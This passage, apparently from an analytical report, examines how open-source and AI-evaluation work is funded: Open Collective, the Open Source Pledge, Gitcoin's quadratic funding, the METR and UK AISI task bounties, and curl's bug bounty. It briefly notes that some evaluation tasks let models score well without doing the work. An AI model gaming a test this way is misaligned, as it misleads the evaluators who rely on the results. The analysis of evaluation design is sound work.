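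The Open Collective Foundation had far more business than Gratipay and did charge for it. It was a fiscal host on the Open Collective website, mainly for community groups but also for some software projects. It had more than 600 collectives by February 2024, when its board announced that the foundation would dissolve at the end of the year.

The pandemic had brought a rush of groups that needed somewhere to hold money. According to Strode (2024), in *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024*, the foundation tripled in size without building the systems to support so many groups, and it could not afford to fix this. An email from the foundation, copied out by a forum user called Corroded, gives two more causes: the foundation offered too many complex services, and it had to pay fees to the company behind the platform. The foundation had stopped taking new groups in late 2023,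 but that was too late to help.

A host with small members can easily end up worse off as it grows. Each new group pays the host a percentage of what it raises, but also brings bills, contracts and questions, which take staff time even when little money is coming in. In reply to Strode's announcement, one user said his organisation would gladly have paid 20 per cent. This single comment suggests that some groups valued the service at more than they were paying, though it doesn't show that others would have paid that much.

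The foundation's projects had about seven months to make other arrangements before its hosting ended on 30 September 2024. Two of its directors, Acuay and Westdijk (2024), write in *An update from Open Collective Foundation’s Board of Directors* that many groups had by then set up their own charities or moved to another host, but many others had closed. Their pages on the platform were frozen, and one employee stayed to finish the paperwork.

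Open Source Collective had its own staff, board and accounts, and kept operating as usual. Gardner reassured its members of this soon after the news in *Regarding the announcement to dissolve Open Collective Foundation*. Open Source Collective was an obvious new host for the foundation's software projects, though moving money from a charity to a business association might not always be possible. The Open Collective platform pointed groups to directories of other hosts and worked on ways for them to keep their pages and regular donors. A project that loses its host has to replace its bank account and contracts, and it may lose monthly gifts if donors have to sign up again.

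The platform company also had trouble covering its own costs. According to a talk at the 2026 FOSDEM conference, *the buyout how the open source community liberated its own platform*, the company started in 2015, raised about $2.8 million from investors and created several of the hosts that used its software. Nickolls says it had only just begun to cover its costs in March 2021. A nonprofit has since taken over the platform, with support from Open Source Collective.

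At 15 per cent of the host fee, the platform would have earned about $189,000 from the fees on Open Source Collective's $12.6 million in 2024, before tips. This income is far steadier than a bounty site's, but it would pay for only one or two software developers. The platform needs other hosts and donors' tips to pay for the rest.

### Most of the money comes from a few companies

Between 2019 and April 2023, sponsors gave more than $33 million through GitHub. In 2022 organisations supplied nearly 40 per cent of the money, and their average gift was nearly 15 times an individual's, which implies that they made only about 4 per cent of the sponsorships. Bountysource also got nearly half its money from companies, which were a small minority of its backers.

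Small gifts rarely add up to a salary. The $150,000 tool in the earlier example would need 1,250 people giving $10 a month, or 84 companies giving $150 a month. Dong (2025) makes the same case for company money in *VoidZero's 2025 Open Source Pledge Report* and adds that individuals' gifts are harder for maintainers to predict. A maintainer with only a few hours for fundraising should probably spend them on companies that use the tool, although losing a large sponsor would hurt much more than losing a small one.

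The Open Source Pledge, which Sentry launched in 2024, tries to get more companies to fund open source. Members promise to pay at least $2,000 a year per developer they employ and publish a report on what they paid. They choose the projects and how to send the money. The pledge never handles the money and takes no cut, according to *Open source isn’t a market economy. It’s a gift economy*, an article based on a conversation with Whitacre, who led the pledge after Gratipay closed. The pledge therefore avoids most of the costs that led Gratipay to close, and Sentry can cover the rest.

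The pledge also gives its members publicity, which free riders don't get. For example, Open Source Pledge reported that it had put their names on the large Nasdaq screen in Times Square. At the time of that report, members had paid $2,650,212 over the previous year. By 2026 the yearly figure had risen to $4,595,963, and the total since launch to $9,200,672, according to Open Source Pledge's *Member Companies*.

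The pledge grew by 73 per cent but still depends on very few companies. Sentry, Posit, HeroDevs and CodeRabbit supplied about two-thirds of the latest yearly total, calculated by multiplying each member's developers by its payment per developer. The 37 members employ only 807 developers in total, and the largest, Posit, has 160. A company with 10,000 developers would owe $20 million a year at the minimum rate, more than four times what all the present members pay together.

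The totals also depend on members' own reports. Zerodha (2025), an Indian stockbroker, says it gave $823,281 in 2025, up from $239,600 the year before. The pledge's list implies about $323,000, almost exactly $500,000 less. Much of Zerodha's giving goes through a fund it set up, and the pledge may count that money differently.

Members' reports show how unevenly the money can be divided. Keygen, a company with two developers, listed $9,541.58 in gifts to 17 recipients in 2025. Three of them, the Zig programming language, the Bevy game engine and electron-builder, received 83 per cent of the money. Nine received less than $60 each, and the smallest gift was $1.42. Keygen sent many of the smaller sums through thanks.dev, another funding platform.

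A larger member gave to fewer projects, with much the same result. SerpApi's *2025 open source sponsorship recap* (2026) lists about $61,000, of which $47,500 went to the foundations behind the web frameworks Rails and Django and to Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites. The data-transfer tool curl, used almost everywhere, received $1,200. Two companies are far too few to show how income is distributed across open source, and a project that gets $1.42 from one sponsor may get thousands from another. But their choices are easy to understand, because a company with $60,000 to give will tend to pick names it knows.

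This kind of giving can also miss safety tools. The pledge asks companies to fund the software they depend on, and GitHub helps them find it by listing the packages their code uses. GitHub sponsored more than 900 of its own dependencies this way at one time. Researchers more often run evaluation harnesses and interpretability libraries on their own machines, so these tools may never appear on a company's list, however much their users rely on them.

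## Gitcoin: matching small gifts by formula

Companies that sponsor open source tend to pick projects they already know. Quadratic funding gives small donors more say in which projects get money. A funder puts up a pool of money, people give to the projects they value, and a formula divides the pool so that a project with many small gifts gets far more of it than a project with a few large ones. Gitcoin, which also handled bounties, has used this formula to fund open-source software.

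### How the formula works

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed the rule. To find what a project should receive, take the square root of each gift, add up the roots and square the sum:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the gifts and F is the project's total funding. The match is F minus the gifts.

Suppose project A gets 100 gifts of $10 and project B gets four gifts of $250, so each raises $1,000. The square root of 10 is about 3.162, so A's 100 roots add up to 316.2. Squaring that gives $100,000, and subtracting the $1,000 in gifts leaves a match of $99,000. B's four roots of about 15.8 add up to 63.2, which gives $4,000 when squared and a match of $3,000. Under a one-to-one match, like GitHub's offer in 2019, each project would receive another $1,000.

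A project with one donor gets no match, because squaring the square root of a gift gives the original amount. The formula also discourages duplication. If A's donors split evenly between two similar projects, each project would receive $25,000, and their combined total would be half of what A received alone.

### Why it is optimal on paper

With ordinary giving, a donor stops when another dollar for the project is worth only $1 to her. If 100 people benefit equally, that dollar is worth $100 to the group, so the project should have received much more money.

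Under quadratic funding, an extra dollar from one of A's 100 donors adds about $100 to A's funding, because the match grows with the gift. She therefore has a reason to keep giving until another dollar of funding is worth only one cent to her. At that point, another dollar is worth $1 to the 100 donors together. This is the right place to stop, because any further dollar would bring less than $1 of benefit.

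The proof for unequal gifts takes one more step. Donor i chooses the gift cᵢ that maximises Vᵢ(F) − cᵢ, where Vᵢ(F) is what the funding is worth to her. Differentiating gives

Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ / (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)

The left side is how much one more dollar of funding is worth to her. The right side sums to 1 across all donors, so the last dollar is worth $1 to them combined, whatever the mix of large and small gifts.

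This result depends on many assumptions. Every donor is a real, separate person who decides alone and in her own interest. People value each project independently of the others and measure that value in money. Each extra dollar of funding does some good, but less than the one before. Donors know what others are giving, though Buterin and colleagues think the result does not depend heavily on this. Donors ignore what the match might cost them in taxes, and the funder pays whatever the formula requires. A dollar's worth of benefit counts the same for everyone, on the assumption that money is already fairly distributed.

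No real funder can pay whatever the formula requires. The matches for A and B alone would cost $102,000. If the pool holds $20,400, the funder has to multiply both matches by 0.2, which gives A a match of $19,800 and B a match of $600. Buterin and colleagues calculate that donors would then stop giving when another dollar of funding was still worth about $5 to them together. That is too early, but much better than having no match, when A's donors would stop while another dollar was still worth $100 to them together.

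### Splitting one gift among false accounts

If a project's only donor gives $1,000 from one account, the project gets no match. If the donor instead gives $100 from each of ten accounts, the square roots of the gifts add up to 100, the formula squares that sum to get $10,000, and the match before any cap is $9,000. A donor who also owns the project gets the original $1,000 back as well.

A limited pool reduces the profit but doesn't remove it. Suppose he enters a worthless project C in the round with A and B. If he gives C $1,000 through ten accounts of $100 each, C receives about $1,650 of the $20,400. If he splits the same $1,000 among 100 accounts, C receives about $10,050, as much as A, whose own match falls by almost half.

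Buterin and colleagues recognise the danger but understate it. They calculate that when the match is scaled to a tenth, fraud is profitable only with more than ten accounts. But they leave out the nine-tenths of the gifts that their formula also passes to the project. With that money included, two accounts are enough to make a profit.

Real people can also collude. In the paper's example, 100 people give $1,000 each to a sham project and split the proceeds, receiving $10,000 each. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of her share, so the group should break up unless its members can watch one another. This offers some protection against theft, but less against supporters who trade very small gifts, since keeping such a promise costs almost nothing. A new $1 gift to B would raise its share of the $20,400 pool by about $25.

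The paper recommends identity checks, audits of small groups that receive large matches, and heavy fines. Giveth, a donation platform, used several defences in a round for developer tools that it ran with Gitcoin in October 2025. It matched only gifts above $1, and donors needed a sufficient score from Passport, a service that collects evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person. A further formula, COCM, gave less weight to donors whose giving looked coordinated.

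Some false accounts still passed the identity checks. Giveth found them through manual analysis but says that removing them made no practical difference to the results after COCM. This suggests that the discounting worked against the accounts Giveth found, but doesn't show whether it worked against any that Giveth missed.

These defences take up donors' time and require staff to run, and the discounting can also hurt genuine communities. Researchers who use the same interpretability library may well work in the same few groups and give to the same projects, which could look like collusion. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge "a bit of a paradox", because the rule is meant to help communities fund what they share but relies on their members not coordinating outside it.

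### Gitcoin's record

Gitcoin numbers its funding programmes. It says that GG20 distributed about $2.2 million, and that GG21, in August 2024, distributed about $933,000 across 11 quadratic funding rounds. Only part of each total went to open-source software.

For GG24, in October 2025, Gitcoin dropped the separate open-source category and divided the programme by subject. Giveth's round for developer tools and infrastructure had a pool of 200,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and a limit of 10,000 per project. That limit is one-fifteenth of the $150,000 that maintenance costs in the invented example, though a tool would also receive its donors' gifts.

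By then, Gitcoin let the people in charge of each subject choose among several funding methods, including quadratic funding, voting systems and payment for past work. Gitcoin's *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round* describes a round that paid for software to coordinate, fund and measure public goods, not for the public goods themselves. Such software may be useful, but the money goes to the funding system rather than to maintainers.

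The matching money comes from Gitcoin's own pool and from partners whom each round's organisers recruit. Gitcoin held most of its pool in ether, the Ethereum network's currency, so the sum available for matching rose and fell with ether's price. In *Gitcoin × Octant Yield-Powered Matching Pilot*, Mathildadv.eth proposed depositing part of the pool with a partner, Octant, which would match the deposit, and spending only the yield. Gitcoin's voters approved the idea. Like an endowment, this arrangement would need a lot of capital to produce a small amount of matching money.

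Gitcoin has since moved away from grants as its main business. In mid-2025 it closed Grants Lab, its largest unit. Gitcoin (2025) reported $17 million in its treasury and two full-time staff, and expected the money to last five to seven years. It also argued that investing in the best projects from earlier rounds, instead of giving them grants, could have returned 100 to 300 times the money, "depending on assumptions". It planned GG25 as a pilot for a new model, in which grant rounds help Gitcoin find companies for an investment fund.

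This plan is of little use to an evaluation harness with a free licence and no company behind it, because investors want a share of future profits and such a tool isn't meant to make any. The plan doesn't include bounties, and neither did the methods offered for GG24.

Running Gitcoin still costs a lot compared with what its recent rounds have paid out. The *Gitcoin DAO 2026 Budget Request*, by Mathildadv.eth, asks for $1,053,469 for governance, work with developers and expansion, which is more than GG21 distributed. Holders of Gitcoin's digital token vote on such requests. One vote on this budget succeeded, but another in February drew 18,840 votes, all in favour, far short of the 2.5 million the rules required (Gitcoin, 2026).

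### EA Community Choice

Manifund tried quadratic funding in August 2024 among supporters of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who fund or work on AI safety. An anonymous donor provided $200,000, according to Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*. Half was the matching pool, and the other half went to participants to give to projects they chose. Each participant could claim $100, plus $100 for each of seven qualifications, such as working full-time for an EA organisation.

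Manifund used the squared sum as each project's claim on the pool, without first subtracting the gifts. This makes little difference to a project with many donors, but it gives some match even to a project with only one.

One commenter on Manifund's announcement reported that the money for participants ran out within hours. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* describes a couple who shared decisions over $600 because one partner had been too late to claim anything. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 340 participants, though some may never have given. The rush is unsurprising because participants were directing somebody else's money. For the same reason, the round could show which projects they preferred but gave little evidence of whether they would spend their own money on them.

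Manifund relied mostly on trust. It accepted people's own descriptions of their qualifications, with a few quick checks, and made every donation public. Nobody could withdraw the money for personal use, which removed the easiest way to profit from false claims. However, participants could give to projects they worked on, and one reader pointed out in the comments that many people would see nothing wrong with trading small donations.

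Another comment described a problem that would exist even if everyone were honest. Three donors have $1 each, and the pool is $3. One supports only project B, another only project C, and the third likes A and B equally. If the third donor splits her dollar, A and B together receive about $2.32 of the pool. If she gives it all to B, B alone receives $2.40. She therefore gets more for the projects she likes by backing the one that is already popular than by giving according to her views. Another commenter replied that the effect is small when each project receives only a little of the pool.

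The matching payments on Manifund's *EA Community Choice* account total $99,230 for 54 projects, and four projects received 64 per cent of that. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, received $24,628, and Act I, a project studying how groups of AI models and people behave together, received $14,830. Half of the 54 projects received less than $500. The only one with "open-source" in its title, a forecasting project, received $735.

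These unequal results may reflect the formula working as intended. When gifts are the same size, a project with ten times as many donors gets 100 times the match. But a maintainer with a small following would have earned very little from this round.

### Assurance contracts

Under an assurance contract, donors pledge money to a project, and the organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a target. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) contrasts this with quadratic funding, which is useful when a community has a shared budget to divide among several projects. An assurance contract needs no such budget. Manifund's ordinary grants already work roughly like assurance contracts, since a project sets a minimum that donors have to reach.

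Suppose that 30 research groups each gain $8,000 a year from a tool, and its maintainers ask each group to pledge $5,000 towards the $150,000 cost, so all 30 must pledge to meet the target. A group that pledges gains $3,000 if the others do too, and loses nothing if they don't. It can't get the tool for free by holding back, because the campaign fails without its pledge.

But a group that expects failure has no reason to do the paperwork. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a version called the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays everyone who pledged if the campaign fails. With a payment of $200, a group does better by pledging, no matter what it expects the others to do. The organiser pays nothing if all 30 groups pledge but owes $5,800 if only 29 do, so she needs some money of her own and a fair idea of what the tool is worth to its users.

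Requiring every group to pledge is risky because one slow finance department could make the campaign fail. The organiser could instead ask each group for $6,000 and go ahead once 25 have agreed. But then a group that expects 25 others to pledge can free ride again by using the tool without paying.

Buterin and colleagues object that Tabarrok's result depends on a project's value jumping at one exact level of funding. They argue that if the value rises smoothly, even steeply, the scheme can leave the project badly underfunded. This is a serious problem for maintenance, because with $145,000 the maintainers could do nearly everything they had planned for $150,000, and users know it. The contract creates an artificial jump by returning all the money when a campaign falls short, but this works only if users believe the maintainers would turn down $145,000.

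For a tool with a few dozen committed users, an assurance contract still looks like the better choice. If 30 users each give the tool $100, and 300 people each give $10 to a more popular project in the same round, both raise $3,000. But from a matching pool of $100,000, the tool would get about $8,800 and the popular project about $91,200. The formula also counts an institution as one donor, however many of its staff depend on the tool.

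With so few users, the maintainers can also speak to each of them before setting a target, which makes Tabarrok's payment less necessary. They could ask the largest users for more than an equal share and offer a year of reviews, repairs and releases in return. But they would have to ask again the following year, and a group that had paid once might wait to see whether the others would fund the work without it.

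## METR and the UK AI Security Institute: bounties for new test tasks

METR and the UK AI Security Institute have both paid bounties to outsiders for new tasks that test AI models. Free riding matters much less here than for shared software, because the buyer wants the task for its own use and can keep it private. METR based its price on how long a skilled person would need to do the task, while the institute based its price on how long the task took to build.

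*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the model must make a slow program for simulating share trades 30 times faster without breaking anything. A human expert needs about eight hours to do this.

### METR's task bounty

METR mainly wanted long tasks. In *Bounty*, an early call for submissions, it asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than 20.

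Authors could first send METR a written plan with the instructions, the steps a solution would need and the scoring method. According to METR's *Specification*, METR replied within a few days to say whether the plan was ready to build. The author then wrote the code, tests for the code and several documentation files. METR's *Documentation* lists a summary, a fuller explanation and records of a human's trial run.

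The trial run was meant to catch faults such as a missing file that made the task impossible, or a loophole that let a model cheat. METR's *Quality Assurance* required the task's author to find a tester who was fairly skilled in the subject and knew nothing about the intended solution. The tester attempted the task with the files and tools an AI model would have, timed the work and logged progress at regular intervals, such as every half hour. The author and tester could split the bounty however they liked.

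METR waived the full trial if there was already good evidence that a task worked, for example because it came from a homework assignment the author had once completed. For tasks too long to test in full, the tester could read the instructions, check the files, sketch an approach and estimate how long the task would take.

METR paid at least $300 for each hour it estimated a professional would need to complete the task. It had earlier described its price as three times the cost of hiring someone to do the work, such as an engineer at $100 an hour. Time spent waiting for a computer did not count, and METR might pay less for steps that repeated earlier ones or that nobody had shown to work. At $300 an hour, a ten-hour task would earn its author $3,000, or $2,400 if four of those hours were repetition and METR paid half the usual rate for them. METR could add a bonus of up to 50 per cent for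 an especially good task, raising $3,000 to as much as $4,500.

METR paid over $100,000 in total. At the base rate, $100,000 would pay for about 333 hours of tasks, or 33 tasks of ten hours each. METR also used the bounty to find people to hire, and offered promising authors a faster application process.

METR stopped accepting new submissions on 18 November 2024, according to its *Introduction*. In *Pausing the Bounty*, METR called the pause indefinite but said it was still "very excited to solicit task ideas and hire people for task development contract work". It gave no reason for the pause.

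### The UK institute's bounty

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, opened its own programme in late 2024 with guidance from METR. It wanted tests of what models can do on their own, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license agent scaffolds, the code that lets a model use tools and recover from errors.

Applicants first submitted only a design, and a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed each one. AISI moved the deadline from 30 November to 14 December because more people were interested than it expected. Applicants whose designs succeeded received £2,000 for computing and got feedback while they built the test. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025 at the latest.

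AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful task, or about £3,000 to £15,000 in total, and more for exceptional work. At those rates, the totals cover between 15 hours of work (£3,000 at £200 an hour) and 150 hours (£15,000 at £100 an hour).

*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, an undated document by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, lists the conditions for acceptance. Each test had to run on Inspect, AISI's evaluation harness, and score its results automatically. The author had to supply tests for any custom tools and show that a person or an advanced model could complete at least one example. This demonstration was much less demanding than METR's full human trial, although Black and colleagues also urged authors to ask an expert how they would do the task.

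A blog post, *Getting started with model evaluations*, describes one prospective applicant's experience. The applicant found the programme two days before the deadline and got Inspect working easily, but was unsure what to submit. After spending some time with the code, they learned that the first stage required only a design, and still wondered whether a few prompts that made a model fail would be enough. The post ends before any submission.

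The experience of a newcomer with two days to spare is weak evidence of how the programme went for people who built something. AISI does not seem to have published a list of winners or the total it paid, so it is hard to tell whether the bounty was good value.

### Two prices for the same task

Suppose a task would take a professional 10 hours to do and its author 40 hours to build. METR would pay about $3,000 however long the author took. AISI would pay £4,000 to £8,000. The table shows what happens if the task takes more or less time to build than planned.

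| Hours to build | METR pays | METR's payment per hour of building | AISI pays, if it accepts the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $3,000 | $200 | £1,500–£3,000 |
| 40 | $3,000 | $75 | £4,000–£8,000 |
| 80 | $3,000 | $37.50 | £8,000–£16,000 |

A METR task author also has to share the money with the tester. If the tester charges $100 an hour for ten hours, the author keeps $2,000 for the 40-hour task, or $50 an hour.

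With METR, the author bears the whole cost of an overrun and keeps the gain from finishing early. AISI said it would base payment on the development time required and on how well the result met its criteria, but did not specify whether it would use the author's own count of hours. If it did, AISI would pay for overruns, and the author would have little reason to hurry. If AISI made its own estimate, a slow author would lose out much as with METR.

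The two methods also encourage different kinds of task. Under METR's terms, authors earn the most per hour from tasks that are quick to build but slow to solve. For example, an author might write a short script that generates a large dataset from hidden rules, then ask the model to work out the rules. METR wanted difficult tasks, so this incentive was mostly useful. But a task might need an elaborate simulated network that takes 40 hours to build, even though an expert could finish the task in one hour. METR's base payment would be only $300, while AISI would pay at least £4,000 if it accepted the hours.

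Basing pay on solving time gives task authors and testers a reason to exaggerate that time. abstractapplic (2025), who wrote a task for METR, raises this problem in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Both the author and the tester earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR later hired other people to do the task under observation, but none of them succeeded, so it had to rely mainly on the tester's figure. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which is almost certainly wrong. abstractapplic vouches for the tester's honesty, and METR's terms let it make its own estimate of the solving time.

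METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete in half of its attempts. An exaggerated task time could therefore make models look more capable than they were, as well as costing METR money. But when abstractapplic repeated the analysis without the tasks whose times METR had only estimated, the trend hardly changed. The effect could be larger for newer models that succeed at the longest tasks, because METR most often has to estimate the times for those tasks.

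Both organisations paid in full only for tasks they accepted. METR's feedback on plans and AISI's design stage should have filtered out many poor ideas before anyone spent 40 hours on them. But an author whose finished task was rejected would still earn nothing for the labour, because AISI's £2,000 was for computing. If one finished task in four were rejected, the author's average payment from METR for the ten-hour task would fall from $3,000 to $2,250.

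METR also reserved the right not to pay authors where payment was illegal or extremely impractical, for example if their bank account was in a country under US sanctions. It advised anyone worried about this to get in touch before starting work.

### Why tasks suit bounties better than maintenance

Bounties for test tasks avoid several of the problems that feature bounties had on Bountysource. METR and AISI reviewed the tasks they were buying, so unpaid maintainers did not have to. They could also pay several authors at once for different tasks, rather than only the first to finish.

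A buyer can check a task against fairly definite conditions. The code has to run, a person has to be able to do the task from the instructions, and the scoring program has to distinguish good answers from bad ones. For tasks that skipped the full trial because earlier evidence supported them, METR suggested submitting an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, then checking that each got the expected score. These checks don't show that a task measures anything important, so the buyer still needs some judgement, but they are much easier to write into an offer than a requirement to keep a library working for a year.

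An author can also write a task without learning how the rest of the collection works, and removing a bad task doesn't damage the others. Maintenance depends much more on knowing the existing code. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with regular maintainers on a small set of issues from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them. If that gap is even roughly typical, a bounty for repairs would have to either pay outsiders for many hours of learning or attract the few people who already know the code.

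### Checking, secrecy and upkeep

Checking tasks can cost as much as buying them. Thomas Kwa said in a reply to abstractapplic's post that METR had spent over $150,000 on paying people to do tasks so that it could time them, plus more on the bounty and the timing systems. Kwa and colleagues report about 460 such attempts at tasks in METR's main collection, of which 286 produced usable times.

Even so, creating the tasks was harder and more expensive than timing people on them, METR researcher David Rein said in an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Both costs rise as models improve and METR needs longer tasks. At $300 an hour, a task that takes a professional a 40-hour week would cost $12,000, and one that takes a working month of 167 hours would cost $50,100, not counting the cost of timing people. By January 2026, METR's time-horizon collection had 31 tasks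 that METR thought would take at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five.

Keeping tasks out of models' training data adds work. METR told authors to keep their files private, post nothing about the task online and turn off chat history if they used ChatGPT. AISI required each test's documentation to include a unique string of characters, which can be used to detect whether the files ended up in training data.

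These precautions rely heavily on trust. As abstractapplic points out, METR could hardly have found out if an author had reused the same ideas elsewhere. Fully private tasks are also scarce. When abstractapplic limited the analysis to those in METR's main collection, only 32 of the 170 tasks in METR's study were left, which Kwa considered too few for a reliable trend.

Accepted tasks still need repairs. Less than a year after publishing its first results, METR (2026) revised the 170 tasks, removing 15 and changing the definitions of 40 others. These changes affected almost a third of the tasks and were usually needed because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could score well without doing the work. METR corrected only the time estimate for another 13. Some of the 170 tasks did not come from the bounty, so the figures don't measure the quality of bounty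 work in particular, but they suggest that a one-off payment covers only part of a task's cost.

AISI planned for this from the start by taking over maintenance of each test it accepted and requiring authors to write notes that would make later changes easier. A test that still works can also become useless once models learn to pass it. Black and colleagues recommended tests that would probably stay difficult for 12 to 24 months, so a buyer would have to keep commissioning new ones.

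### Where the tasks went

METR put abstractapplic's task, and presumably others from the bounty, into its Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) collection. It is unclear how many HCAST tasks came from the bounty. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks in their 2025 study, and METR added another 73 to its time-horizon tests in 2026, after they passed its quality checks.

Outsiders can use only a small part of HCAST. The full collection has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar problems, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study that used the 11 public families. These include building a simple web server and breaking into a deliberately insecure database. METR withholds most of the rest.

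METR shared more of the software for building and running tasks. METR's *Resources* offers outsiders a standard task format, a basic workbench for trying tasks out, a set of tasks, and advice on testing models. METR also made its evaluation harness, Vivaria, open source, but has since moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect. It still pays for long tasks by other means. For example, it funded and developed MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks, with the research organisation Epoch AI (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*).

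AISI published its template and acceptance rules, but accepted tests went into a private repository, according to Black and colleagues. In June 2026 AISI announced that it was making parts of its evaluation software open source. It is unclear whether these include any tests or scaffolds from the bounty.

Other researchers therefore got the formats, some of the tools and METR's published results, but few of the tasks. Releasing more tasks would let outsiders check the results, but it would also make those tasks less useful for testing future models.

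## curl and the Internet Bug Bounty: when submissions become cheap to write

METR and AISI had their own staff to check the tasks they bought. Open-source projects that offer bounties for security flaws usually leave the checking to their maintainers, who have to read every report, correct or not. curl, the data-transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 because too many reports were false. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards for years, paused two months later because people were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

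### How curl's bounty ended

Daniel Stenberg founded curl and has worked on it full-time since 2019. In April 2019 the project launched its bounty on HackerOne, a company whose website handles reports of security flaws. By the time the bounty closed on 31 January 2026, it had paid researchers over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. Stenberg thought the bounty had clearly made curl better.

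In earlier years, more than 15 per cent of the reports had described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, blamed "AI slop", worthless reports generated with AI and submitted unchecked. Only about 20 per cent of that year's reports were obviously slop, but he suspected that AI had a part in many of the others.

Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team looked at each report, usually spending half an hour each but sometimes as long as three hours, so a report took 1.5 to 12 hours of their combined time. When 15 per cent of reports are real, the team reads between five and six false ones for each vulnerability, which takes 8.5 to 68 hours. At 5 per cent, it reads 19, which takes 28.5 to 228 hours. The upper figures are surely too high, since few reports would have needed four people for three hours each.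 But some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and a single false report could use up all of that time.

curl received seven reports in sixteen hours at the start of one week in January 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 16 January. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying bounties two weeks later. Joshua Rogers, who is well known for finding bugs with AI, thought ending the payments was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

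Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the problem. HackerOne's figures make this less certain, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in reports over the same year. Stenberg said he didn't know why curl was different.

### After the money stopped

Reports fell sharply in February. But curl had also started taking them through GitHub instead of HackerOne, so it was hard to tell whether that move or the end of rewards was responsible. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and reports rose again. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16 per cent were real vulnerabilities. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day.

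Better AI tools are a more likely explanation for the improved quality than the end of the bounty. Developers from Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, and curl's decision can hardly have changed what people sent to those projects.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Some came from security companies. Staff at one, Aisle, found 35 over about a year and wrote dozens of changes to curl's code. curl therefore didn't need a bounty to attract people who look for flaws. A small interpretability library probably can't expect the same, because finding a flaw in curl, which has an estimated 30 billion installations, is much better publicity.

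The real findings then became a burden too. In July 2026 the maintainers took a month off from security reports, but promised to keep serving companies with paid support contracts. A worried company could have bought a contract, but Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that none did. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried. Free riding could also explain it, since existing customers were already paying for some of the maintainers to work on curl full-time.

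From 26 October, curl asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that others could help assess and fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, so the project still handles the most serious flaws privately.

### The Internet Bug Bounty's different problem

HackerOne runs the Internet Bug Bounty with money from software companies. The programme has paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to an InfoWorld report quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne's rules, however, give its starting year as 2013. The person who found a flaw received 80 per cent of each reward, and the project that fixed it received 20 per cent. The programme paid only after the project had confirmed the flaw, fixed it and published a notice about it.

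The project's share of a $1,000 reward was $200, however many false reports its maintainers had read to find the real one. If one report in 20 is real and each takes 1.5 hours to check, maintainers spend 30 hours checking reports for that $200. That is less than $7 an hour, not counting the time needed to fix the bug.

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI-assisted research was uncovering more flaws, more quickly, and that "the balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted". Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*, a French news report, says that AI had increased the number of submissions without improving their quality. curl made that complaint in 2025, but it does not appear in HackerOne's statement. It would also be an odd reason for this programme to pause,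 because projects had already filtered out false reports before anyone could claim a reward.

HackerOne said it would pay for submissions already under review and look for incentives that would lead to more fixes. It had not reopened the programme by June. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, has no budget of its own for rewards, so the pause also ended rewards there. The pause announced in Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* was still in force in August.

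False reports are still a problem for some bounties. On 1 October 2026, Google's bounty for its own open-source software stopped accepting reports of product flaws because automated submissions had increased and most of them were invalid. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) also reports that Google is directing researchers to other schemes, including one that pays for security improvements, and has promised an update in early 2027.

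A project can reduce false reports by being stricter about what it accepts and from whom. Stricter rules help much less when a project has too many real findings, because it needs more people to fix them.

### Why a bounty attracts bad submissions

A submission is worth sending when p × B is greater than the cost of writing it, where B is the bounty and p is the chance of acceptance. In an invented example, the bounty is $1,000 and a plausible submission takes $200 worth of time to write. A submission with a 1 per cent chance of acceptance would earn $10 on average, for an average loss of $190. If AI reduces the cost of writing to $2, the same submission makes an average profit of $8.

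Suppose people spend a total of $200 to send 100 of these submissions, and one submission earns $1,000. If the maintainer takes an hour to review each one, at $50 an hour, finding that one good result takes $5,000 of work.

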